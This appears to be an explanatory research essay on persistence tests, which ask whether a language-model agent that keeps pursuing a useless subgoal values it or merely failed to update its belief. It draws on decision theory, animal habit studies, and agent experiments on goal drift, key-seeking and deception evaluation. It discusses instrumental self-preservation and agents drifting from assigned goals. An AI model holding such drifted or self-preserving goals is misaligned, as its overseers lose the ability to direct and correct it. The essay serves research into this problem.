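# Verifying that a language-model agent believes a subgoal has stopped paying off

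## What a persistence test assumes about the agent's beliefs

In a persistence test, an experimenter makes one of an AI agent's intermediate aims useless partway through a task, tells the agent so, and records whether it keeps pursuing that aim. An agent that keeps going may want the thing for its own sake, or it may not have taken in or accepted what it was told. The result is therefore evidence about the agent's values only if the experimenter also knows something about its beliefs.

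### Agents, subgoals and two kinds of value

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model writes a command, a tool (such as a search engine, file system, or job scheduler) executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. This cycle often repeats for dozens or hundreds of steps. The end goal is what the user asked for, and a subgoal is anything the agent pursues on the way to it.

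Most agents choose subgoals somewhere in the model's reasoning, but *SelfGoal* (2024) describes an agent that chooses them in an explicit step. The agent keeps a tree of subgoals. At each turn, the software prompts the language model to select the subgoals that will help most with the main goal in the current situation, and to split up any that are too general. The software adds the selected subgoals to the prompt from which the model picks its next action. Such an agent should drop a subgoal once it stops helping, provided that the model's judgement of what helps is up to date.

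A subgoal has instrumental value for an agent if the agent pursues it only because it helps with something else. It has intrinsic value (many writers on AI say "terminal") if the agent would pursue it whether or not it helped with anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that helping satisfies their needs, which may be good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that is good for no further reason.

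That entry is about what is good, whereas a persistence test is about what an agent wants, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is more relevant here. *Desire* notes that a person can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else, as a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. It also notes that in a rational person, the strength of an instrumental desire depends on how much the person wants the end and how useful the means appears. The desire weakens when the person comes to see the means as less useful, which may happen some time after the means has stopped working, or never.

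### Why it matters whether a means has become an end

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) surveys work by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, who both count self-preservation among the means that serve almost any end, because an agent that stops running cannot finish its task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's claim that even agents with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would in many conditions care about it instrumentally. It also cites Gallow, who thinks the argument supports only a bias in that direction. The two kinds of concern call for different responses from the people in charge of an agent. An agent that guards its access to a server only because its task needs the server should give up the access when it learns that the task no longer does, but that information gives an agent that values the access for itself no reason to give it up.

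Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a slight confusion of means and ends can do. Their model has three states. The first gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. The second, the means, gives a reward of −1 per step. The third, the end, gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the first state. An agent that optimises this true reward passes through the means as fast as it can. If the agent instead optimises a reward that wrongly assigns M/20 to the means, it receives M/20 at every step it stays there, while a trip to the end gives M only once in a long cycle. If the cycle is long enough, the agent stays at the means for good, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest the model allows.

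Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about a flawed reward of the form (1 − β)r + βV, up to scale and shift. Here r is the true reward, V is the value of a state (roughly, how much better than average the rewards from there on will be under the best policy), and β is the degree of confusion. For any fixed minimum of β, however small, the agent ends up stuck at the means once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. In their model, the reward is flawed because designers learned it from people's choices, and people choose useful things as well as enjoyable ones. The model does not describe an agent whose values shift during a task.

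There is also some evidence that agents' goals shift during tasks. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, found that the goals agents stated at the end of a simulation departed further from the assigned goal the longer they had spent on an instrumental one. Stated goals are only reports, though, and a persistence test has the advantage of examining what the agent does.

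### The credits example

Suppose an agent must finish 20 data jobs before a deadline and can also collect credits. Collecting a credit takes one step and at first saves five steps of job time, for a net saving of four. At step 30 the agent receives an update message that all jobs now run at full speed and credits have no effect. Collecting a credit now wastes a step, but the agent keeps doing it.

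Before step 30, an agent that wants only to finish the jobs and an agent that has also come to want credits for their own sake will both collect credits, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. The update is supposed to separate them by removing the instrumental reason to collect credits and leaving only the intrinsic one, if there is one.

1. Since step 30, collecting credits has been useless for finishing the jobs.
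2. The experimenter told the agent so.
3. The agent believes it.
4. The agent goes on collecting credits.
5. Therefore the agent values credits for themselves.

The experimenter can settle premise 1 by reading the task's code, and premises 2 and 4 by reading the run's log, but neither settles premise 3. Experimental psychologists would ask for a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the experimenter's change had its intended effect on the subject.

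Skipping the check is understandable, because we routinely assume premise 3 about other people and are mostly right. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) states the rule behind this assumption, which is that exposure to a fact is normally enough for knowing it, at least when the fact bears on one's interests. For example, a man who was awake and watching while somebody loaded a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that he did not know it was loaded. Dennett adds that exposure is only normally sufficient. For a language-model agent, exposure means that some words were in its input, perhaps among thousands of others, and we need experiments to find out whether that is normally sufficient.

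Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, criticize tests for deception for the same gap. In many of these tests, experimenters establish what a model believes in one context and then assume that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues reason that an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can guess at the third. An animal's desires can more or less be taken for granted (it wants to eat and to avoid being eaten), so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt. In the credits example, the experimenter observes the action, assumes the belief and infers the desire, although other pairs of belief and desire would produce the same run of credits.

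In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a grid drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that an association from training, between keys and progress in games, competes with the task in the prompt; they do not conclude that the agent values keys. A persistence test assumes that the agent believes the key is useless, but they did not measure this belief. An agent that wrongly expected to need the key could have behaved the same way.

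Elsewhere in the same study, the researchers did compare actions with beliefs. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of that agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and on an open grid two of them are often equally good. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a wrong move reflects a wrong goal.

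### How premise 3 can fail

In the credits example the belief can fail to form in at least four ways.

- The agent did not notice the message, which arrived in the middle of other tool output, and it planned step 31 just as it had planned step 29.
- The agent noticed the message but distrusted it, having watched credits save time all along and having no means of checking the sender.
- The agent took the message for part of a test (researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness), and so did not treat it as news about how the jobs would run.
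- The agent repeated the message, even copied it into its notes, but did not use it in choosing what to do next.

In the first case, the agent has a stale belief, meaning one that was true earlier in the task but that it hasn't revised since the facts changed. In the last case, a reader of the agent's notes would say that it clearly knew the facts had changed.

The conclusion can also be false when premise 3 holds. The agent may believe that credits have no effect and keep collecting them for a reason other than valuing them, most obviously habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any thought of what its owner will believe. Thirty steps of profitable credit-collecting, or a lot of similar practice in training, might leave an agent with a similar habit.

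Some persistence may even be useful. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) tested a model that sets itself an internal subgoal and holds it for a fixed number of steps. With a new subgoal at every step, the model predicted text worse than it did with no subgoals (a loss of 1.674 against 1.640, where lower is better). When it held each subgoal for three steps, the loss fell to 1.544. That model is very different from an agent with a job queue, but the result suggests why training might favour continuing for a while with a slightly outdated aim. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that when language models write code, their internal encoding of a subgoal lasts while they carry it out, and the next subgoal then replaces it. So if the agent spends one more credit at step 31, it may just be finishing a plan it made before the message came, though twenty more would need another explanation.

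An unclear instruction, like a habit, can keep an agent pursuing a subgoal it no longer believes is worthwhile. Suppose the original instructions told the agent to collect a credit whenever one was available. The update message doesn't withdraw that order, so an obedient agent might follow it while believing it to be pointless. Smith and colleagues give a similar case with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained, without being asked, that it had done so to thwart him. A scorer who looked only at the letter would have recorded a deception, but the full reply looks more like an attempt to refuse while keeping to the format.

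### What "believes" means here

In the working sense used here, an agent believes that credits have no effect to the extent that it acts in ways that make sense if they have none, says when asked that they have none, and draws the consequences. For example, it might leave credit stops out of a revised schedule or advise another agent not to bother with them. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Because belief in this sense is a matter of degree, it is often convenient to speak of the agent's credence, the probability it gives to a claim such as "credits still help".

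This notion of belief comes from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer, whether or not it is conscious. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) includes a passage in which he makes this explicit for computers.

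The definition includes reports and consequences because action alone would leave it too loose. On Stalnaker's account, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to language agents, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if the belief were true. If two agents believe the update message equally firmly, the one that wants the jobs done will go straight to the jobs, while the one that wants credits will keep collecting them. An observer can therefore infer the belief from the action only if they already know what the agent wants, which is what the persistence test was meant to discover.

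Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly tested whether language models behave consistently enough for such a notion of belief to be useful. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment gave the higher result. For each case they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the log-odds of choosing an action rose linearly with the log-odds of that belief. They then inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

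For highly capable models, the prediction ranked outcomes correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. It was much less accurate for weaker models. The result supports treating a strong model's reports and decisions as signs of the same underlying state. However, it covers only yes-or-no questions about a fixed situation, while the credits agent has to revise a belief it has relied on for thirty steps.

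Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts while it reasons, so two running copies of the same model can differ in how strongly they believe something. Smith and colleagues hold that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. When they told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. When the prompt instead cast Gemini as a character in an invented scene, it nearly always stopped playing the character as soon as they told it that it could. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about what this agent believes at step 31 of this run, given its own history of credits. If the experimenter shows the update message to a fresh copy of the same model and the copy explains it correctly, that shows only that the model can understand the message.

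## Why continued pursuit cannot by itself separate belief from value

An agent can find an update message quite credible and still have good reason to carry on as before. Let p be the agent's credence, after it has read the message, that credits still help. Let S be the number of steps a credit saves if they do, and c the number of steps it takes to collect one. Finally, let I be the intrinsic value of a credit, measured as the number of steps the agent would give up for one that did nothing. An agent that weighs these up sensibly collects a credit when

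pS + I > c.

In the credits example, S is 5 and c is 1. If the agent has no intrinsic interest in credits (I = 0), it keeps collecting them whenever p exceeds 0.2. Suppose it thinks the message is 75 percent likely to be true. Then p is 0.25, and a credit saves 1.25 steps on average but takes one step to collect, so the agent keeps collecting credits only because they help with the jobs. It would stop only if it were at least 80 percent sure that the message was true.

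The break-even credence is c/S, so the problem gets worse the more steps the subgoal used to save. If each credit had saved 20 steps, the agent would have to be 95 percent sure that credits no longer saved any before it stopped collecting them. Experimenters have a reason to choose a subgoal that saves many steps, since the agent must adopt it before anyone can test whether the agent will drop it. But with such a subgoal, a slight doubt that it has stopped helping is enough to keep the agent pursuing it.

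Stopping is more informative than continuing. If the agent stops, then 5p + I is at most 1, so p is at most 0.2 and I is at most one step, assuming neither is negative. If it continues, it may be certain that credits work and not value them for their own sake, or it may be certain that they don't work and value them highly anyway. A weak belief and a modest value can also combine to keep it going. With p = 0.1 and I = 0.6, the agent continues, although neither would be enough alone.

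### Varying the stakes

An experimenter can separate p from I by varying S. They prepare two versions of the task and send the same message in both. Before the update, credits save five steps in one version and ten in the other. The experimenter then copies each run just after the message and offers the copies credits at different prices to find the highest price the agent will pay. (Prices can include fractions of a step if the agent pays in job time.) According to the inequality, this threshold equals pS + I, so plotting it against S gives a straight line with slope p and intercept I.

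Suppose the thresholds are 2.25 steps at S = 5 and 3.5 steps at S = 10. Putting five more steps at stake raised the threshold by 1.25, so the credence p is 1.25/5 = 0.25. At S = 5, that credence accounts for 1.25 of the 2.25 steps, which leaves I = 1. The threshold at S = 5 could not have shown this alone, because an agent with p = 0.45 and I = 0 would also have a threshold of 2.25, as would one with p = 0 and I = 2.25. At S = 10, the first agent's threshold would be 4.5 and the second's would still be 2.25.

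This calculation assumes that the values add together as they do in the inequality, that p does not change with the stakes, and that the agent chooses without noise. The table shows what the experimenter would conclude about several agents, only one of which fits the inequality as it stands.

| The agent | Threshold at S = 5 | Threshold at S = 10 | Estimated p | Estimated I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
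| Fits the inequality, with p = 0.25 and I = 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Has I = 0, and a p that falls from 0.45 to 0.35 as the stakes rise | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Has p = 0.5 and I = 0, but values ten saved steps as if they were seven | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Has p = 0, and an intrinsic value of S/4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Has p = 0.25 and I = 0, and expects graders to reward each credit with the equivalent of one step | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

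An agent's credence could plausibly fall as the stakes rise, since the agent may read a message about a very useful tool more carefully than one about a minor convenience. Here the fall produces exactly the same thresholds as an intrinsic value of one step. Diminishing returns have a similar effect, because further savings are worth less to the agent once it is sure of meeting its deadline. The line then flattens, and the experimenter credits the agent with a value it doesn't have.

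The experimenter makes the opposite error with the agent whose intrinsic value is S/4. This agent knows that credits are useless but still wants them, in proportion to how useful they used to be, and the experimenter concludes that it merely has doubts about the message. The error matters because this case resembles the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues modelled.

A reward that the agent expects from graders adds a term to the left side of the inequality. If that term does not change with S, the experimenter will count it as intrinsic value.

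Noise makes both estimates unreliable, especially the estimate of I. With these two stakes, I equals twice the threshold at S = 5, minus the threshold at S = 10. If each threshold may be off by half a step, p may be off by 0.2 and I by 1.5, which is more than the value of I in the example. Repeated runs reduce the error. The threshold is then the price at which the agent buys half the time.

Testing a third stake would also show whether the line is straight. At S = 20, the agent that fits the inequality should spend 6 steps, and one with diminishing returns will probably spend fewer. But an intrinsic value proportional to S also gives a straight line, as does a fixed reward from graders, so testing more stakes would never reveal either one.

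### What choices reveal about a rational agent

Decision theorists have long tried to infer beliefs and desires from choices, and Frank Ramsey worked out a method in the 1920s. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that he starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the agent, that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false. The result of a coin toss usually works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the test for even odds: the agent prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails. Ramsey then uses these even gambles to measure how much the agent values various outcomes, and derives credences from those values. For example, if a gamble yields A when a claim is true and B when it is false, and the agent is indifferent between the gamble and getting X for certain,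 then its credence in the claim is (X − B)/(A − B), where each letter stands for a measured value.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the best-known result of this kind. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list its components: possible states of the world, consequences, acts that lead to a consequence in each state, and the agent's preferences among those acts. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. On the usual reading, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences.

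That reading is incomplete, as *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) explains, because the probabilities are unique only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, and nothing in the agent's choices can establish that it is. If we replace the probabilities p with any others, q, that give every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state by p/q for that state, the product of probability and utility stays the same in every state, and so does every choice. An observer could even assign identical beliefs to all of Savage's decision-makers, however differently they behave, by adjusting their utilities.

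The varied-stakes method has the same weakness. The choices of the agent with p = 0.25 also fit a credence of 0.5, provided that a step is worth half as much to it if credits help and one and a half times as much if they don't. A credit at S = 5 is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 steps, as before, and giving up one step is still an average loss of one step. The two descriptions therefore predict the same choices at every stake, however many steps the agent must give up for a credit.

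In the credits example, a step might be worth more if the message is false, because the deadline is then close, whereas a true message means the agent has time to spare. Suppose a step is worth three times as much when the message is false. An agent that is 90 percent sure the message is true, and values only finished jobs, then has a 10 percent chance of saving four steps net, each worth three (an expected gain of 1.2), and a 90 percent chance of wasting one step worth one (an expected loss of 0.9). The expected gain is larger, so the agent collects the credit as a precaution in case the message is false.

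Baccelli also notes that choices reveal desires better than they reveal beliefs. Rescaling the utilities within a state does not change how the agent ranks consequences there. This suggests a way to measure I without knowing p. The experimenter could offer to sell the agent a credit, where the credit arrives and the agent pays only if credits are useless. A rational agent that accepts must value a useless credit at more than the price, whatever its credence.

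The offer fails if the agent assigns zero probability to credits being useless. Baccelli shows that the agent's choices then reveal nothing about its utilities in the state where credits are useless, so it behaves just like an agent that doesn't care what happens in that state. An agent that missed the update message and is still certain that credits work would be indifferent to the offer, whatever its terms. The agent would also have to believe the experimenter's description of the offer, so the measurement again depends on its trust in messages.

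All of this assumes that the probabilities and utilities correspond to something in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports the objection that they need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, even if its preferences satisfy every axiom. It adds that inference to the best explanation seems to favour treating them as the agent's real beliefs and desires.

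### Irrational agents and changed environments

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn about an agent without assuming that it is rational. The paper describes the agent, in this case a human, using a reward function for what it wants and a planner that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains every bias and limitation, so a stale belief about credits would belong there. The paper assumes the easiest case for the observer, who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

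The observer still cannot rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Such a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out such planners, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. On that measure, several silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The agent might want nothing and follow a fixed script, or it might want, at each moment, precisely the action it takes. It might even want the reverse and choose the worst action every time. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length with the signs of both reward and planner reversed. These results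 hold for programming languages in which such operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the silly ones.

People still judge one another's preferences, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. The inequality pS + I > c is one such assumption. A poor assumption can lead to wrong inferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn about a common one. Many methods treat an agent's mistakes as random noise, so they misinterpret repeated mistakes. If an agent collects 20 useless credits in a row because of one stale belief, such a method will attribute the behaviour to a preference for credits, since noise would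 hardly produce the same mistake 20 times.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, return to a rational agent and assume that the observer also knows the agent's utility. They ask whether the agent's behaviour in one environment then reveals enough about its beliefs to predict what it will do in another. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it is right about what each of its actions causes in the original environment.

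Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, whose effects depend partly on blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of the new patients and the second in 80 percent. In the other, the rates are 80 and 40 percent. Although the AI's goal is known and its record is perfect, an observer cannot tell which model it has, and therefore which treatment it will prefer.

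Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that knows something has changed but not how. They prove that an observer then cannot use the agent's earlier behaviour to rule out any action. A message such as "we have updated the scheduler" leaves the agent in this position, and an agent that keeps collecting credits after reading it may well want only finished jobs.

A precise message helps. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action when the change sets a variable to a known value. The condition is easier to meet if that value was common before the change. Observing the agent in several environments also helps. An experimenter could therefore include earlier stretches of the task in which credits have no effect, to see whether the agent ignores them after learning this for itself.

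Bellot and colleagues later drop the assumption that the observer knows the agent's utility. Without some other assumption about how the real utility relates to the observed one, the observer cannot use the agent's behaviour to rule out any action in a new environment. Observers in a persistence test are normally in this position.

### Devaluing the outcome and breaking the link

Psychologists who study animal learning face a similar problem. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects the lever to deliver it, or for some other reason. In an outcome devaluation experiment, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat while the lever is absent, then tests whether the rat still presses the lever.

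Adams and Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made one group ill after it ate the earned kind and the other ill after it ate the free kind. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no pellets, those averse to the earned kind pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so the difference must have come from what the rats had learned about which food the lever produced.

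These experiments usually check that the devaluation worked, most simply by offering the animal the food. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* describes a test in which mice in both groups at first ate most of the 50 pellets offered in their home cages. After one group had been made ill, it ate significantly fewer. In the later lever test, however, the groups did not differ significantly. The consumption test let the researchers rule out the explanation that the mice still liked the pellets.

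The lever test takes place without food because an animal that still received the spoiled food could learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a test in which the lever produced nothing for five minutes and then produced food again for 25 minutes. Only the first five minutes show what the rats had learned before the test. Likewise, an agent that collects a credit after the update message and then sees that the jobs finish no sooner has learned something the message did not teach it. To measure the effect of the message, the experimenter should look at the agent's first choice after it or hide the job times from then on.

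Contingency degradation is a closer parallel to the credits example than devaluation is. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a change in which a reward at first follows only a certain action and later arrives whether or not the animal performs it. The reward is as good as before, but the action no longer affects whether the animal gets it. The same change occurs in the credits example, since according to the update message the jobs now run at full speed with or without credits. To devalue the outcome instead, the experimenter would tell the agent that the user no longer needs the jobs.

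The consumption test doesn't carry over to contingency degradation. It shows whether the animal has stopped wanting the food. After degradation, the animal should want the food as much as before but believe something different about the lever, and watching it eat won't show whether that belief has changed.

With people, an experimenter can test the belief directly. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues with patients who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. After the experimenters told them that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than the healthy participants, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who recorded only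 the responses might have concluded that the patients still wanted the worthless outcomes.

### Habit as a third explanation

Gillan and colleagues interpret this pattern as weak control by goals and too much reliance on habit. In this literature, a habit is an action that a cue triggers because the action was rewarded in the presence of that cue, whatever the outcome is worth now. An animal with a habit may keep pressing even when it neither wants the food nor expects to get it.

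Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, makes the idea more exact. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) compares agents that plan using a model of their environment to agents that store a value for each action. When something local changes, an agent with a model can usually revise that part of the model and work out the consequences. An agent with stored values has to relearn every value the change affects.

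Suppose the credits agent stores a value of +4 for collecting a credit, which was the net saving before the update. The true value is now −1. If each credit it collects moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards −1, the agent will collect 16 more credits before the stored value falls below zero. During that time, it would be hard to say that the agent believes credits help, since it may have no representation of what credits do, and equally hard to say that it values them for their own sake.

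Moskovitz and colleagues built an artificial agent that shows such persistence, using two neural networks. One chooses the actions, and a simpler one gradually learns what the agent does most often. The training objective rewards success but penalises complexity in the simple network and disagreement between the two. If the link between action and reward breaks early in training, the agent adapts quickly. After long training, the simple network favours the old action so strongly that departing from it incurs a large penalty, and the agent persists for longer. Disabling the simple network reduces this persistence, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, partly protects rats from becoming inflexible.

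The agent in this model learns by changing its weights, the numbers inside its networks, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it performs a task. If a language-model agent acquires a habit within 30 steps, it would have to do so by continuing a pattern from its own transcript. A habit adds another term to the left side of the inequality. The varied-stakes method counts this term as intrinsic value if it is the same at S = 5 and S = 10, but counts part of it as belief if bigger savings produce stronger habits.

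Varying how long the agent collects credits before the update would not isolate habit, because habit, belief and value drift all predict more persistence after longer practice. Habits grow with practice, but an agent that has watched 50 credits save time also has more reason to doubt a message that they no longer do. Its values may have drifted further with time too, as agents' stated goals did in *Technical Report*.

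Practice does not reliably produce habits. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment with ten rats, half of which worked for sucrose and half for grain pellets. Both groups pressed the lever at similar rates during training, but only the sucrose group became insensitive to devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required. Anyone who attributes an agent's persistence to either habit or value therefore needs evidence for that explanation.

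### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of outcome devaluation for AI agents, which nobody has yet run. They want to know whether weak control by goals or excessive habit could produce compulsive behaviour in people. Two identical copies of an agent learn from rewards how to respond to various cues, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback.

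Because many mechanisms can solve such a simple task, Schulz and Scheuber supplement the measure of whether the agent keeps responding with a test of whether it knows which response earns which outcome, and an intervention that silences the network's cue-to-response pathway. If weak goal-directed control causes the persistence, the agent should persist after both brief and long training, do badly on the knowledge test, and keep persisting after the pathway is silenced. If habit causes it, the agent should persist only after long training, pass the knowledge test, and stop once the pathway is silenced.

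Schulz and Scheuber do not discuss intrinsic value, but their tests can be extended to it. An agent that wants the outcome for its own sake should pass the knowledge test and keep responding when the habit pathway is switched off, a combination that neither of their accounts predicts. Switching off that pathway requires a network in which goal-directed control and habit are separate enough to disable one of them. An experimenter may not find that separation in an agent built on a large language model, and would then have to rely on behaviour alone. Schulz and Scheuber have a further reason to distrust behaviour in language models, since training text describes how people with habits behave and a model may simply reproduce the description.

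Under the proposal, the experimenter can devalue the outcome either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase and letting the agent find out from experience. Schulz and Scheuber call the first method "description" and the second "consequences". To illustrate why the choice of method can matter, they cite a study in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted similarly when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, those who had only been told about the shock did not react.

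A persistence test only tells the agent about the change, but the experimenter could add a group that learns from consequences. In the credits example, one copy of the agent would read the update message, while another would get no message but would collect credits for a stretch of the task and see that the jobs finish no sooner. If the copy that saw the results stops and the copy that read the message doesn't, credits probably have no great intrinsic value for the agent, and the message failed to change either its belief or its habit. If both copies continue, doubt about the message can't be the whole explanation, and a habit built on stored values should have faded if the stretch was long enough. Intrinsic value then becomes more plausible, though both copies could also continue because they expect a reward from graders.

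## Persistence experiments on language-model agents

Several experiments give an agent a subgoal that has stopped helping, or never helped, and record whether the agent pursues it. None sends the agent an update message like the one in the credits example. In most, the agent must work out for itself that the subgoal is useless, so the results depend heavily on what it could know from its instructions.

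### Keys without doors

In the simplest case, Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a grid, which left the key useless. GPT-OSS-20B, which could see the whole grid at every step, picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. But it reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, and on average 97.2 percent of its moves were optimal. Of its very few non-optimal moves, 75 percent went towards the key, and some of those would have gone that way by chance.

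The prompt described what keys do but not whether the agent needed one. It explained that a key "can unlock doors" and that the agent must pick up the key before it could open a door, and it instructed the agent to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path. The example grid contained both a key and a door. In a grid without a door, the agent therefore had to infer from the missing letter D that none of the guidance about keys applied. The researchers ran the model at its low reasoning setting, which probably made this inference harder.

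An attentive reader of that prompt would have known that the key was useless. The study's probes could not show whether the agent knew this, because they had categories for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal, but not for keys.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them ran over a key. The agent picked up this key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with about 50 percent if it had chosen a path at random. Picking up the key added no steps, so the cost c in the inequality pS + I > c is zero. The agent then has reason to prefer the path with the key if it thinks there is any chance a key will be useful, or if it likes keys even slightly. The higher pickup rate therefore need not mean a stronger attraction. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, against 75.5 percent in matching grids without a key.

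A simple improvement would be to add a sentence to the prompt saying that this grid has no doors and the key does nothing. If the agent then left the key alone, the most likely explanation for the original result would be that the agent had failed to infer this on its own.

### Switching back from an instrumental goal

In the main experiment of *Technical Report*, a subgoal stops being useful partway through a long task. The agent manages a portfolio for a simulated hedge fund, and its end goal is to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. The system prompt instructs it to maximise returns first, until the fund has $5 billion under management, because a fund of that size can make larger environmental investments. The agent must then switch immediately to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The returns phase lasts between 2 and 64 steps, and the emissions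 phase always lasts ten. The researchers set in advance when the fund reaches $5 billion, so the agent's actions do not affect the timing.

The researchers did not tell the agent when the first phase ended. They warned it in the system prompt that it would have to keep track of the fund's size, which required calling a particular tool. An agent that didn't call the tool could keep buying profitable stocks because it still believed the first phase was under way, and the researchers would count this as goal drift.

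Two scores measured drift against a baseline run that had no first phase. One used the share of its budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks, and the other used the share of its final portfolio that was still in high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never fell short of its baseline on purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of maximising returns, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely low-emission stocks after the switch, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the first phase had lasted.

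At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state the goal it was "generally following", and a second model classified the answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture. The answers mostly matched the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini often did. But when the first phase lasted 32 or 64 steps with no other pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both scores yet stated a wrong goal less often.

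These answers are only a partial check on belief, because the agents were asked about their goal, not whether the fund had reached $5 billion or whether higher returns still served a purpose. Some agents volunteered that information. In one run, Sonnet said it was in the second phase because the fund had passed the threshold. Haiku evidently remembered its instructions in a run where investors' messages had also been urging it to favour profit. It described both phases correctly, including the complete change to minimising emissions, but then said it was now selecting stocks purely for performance.

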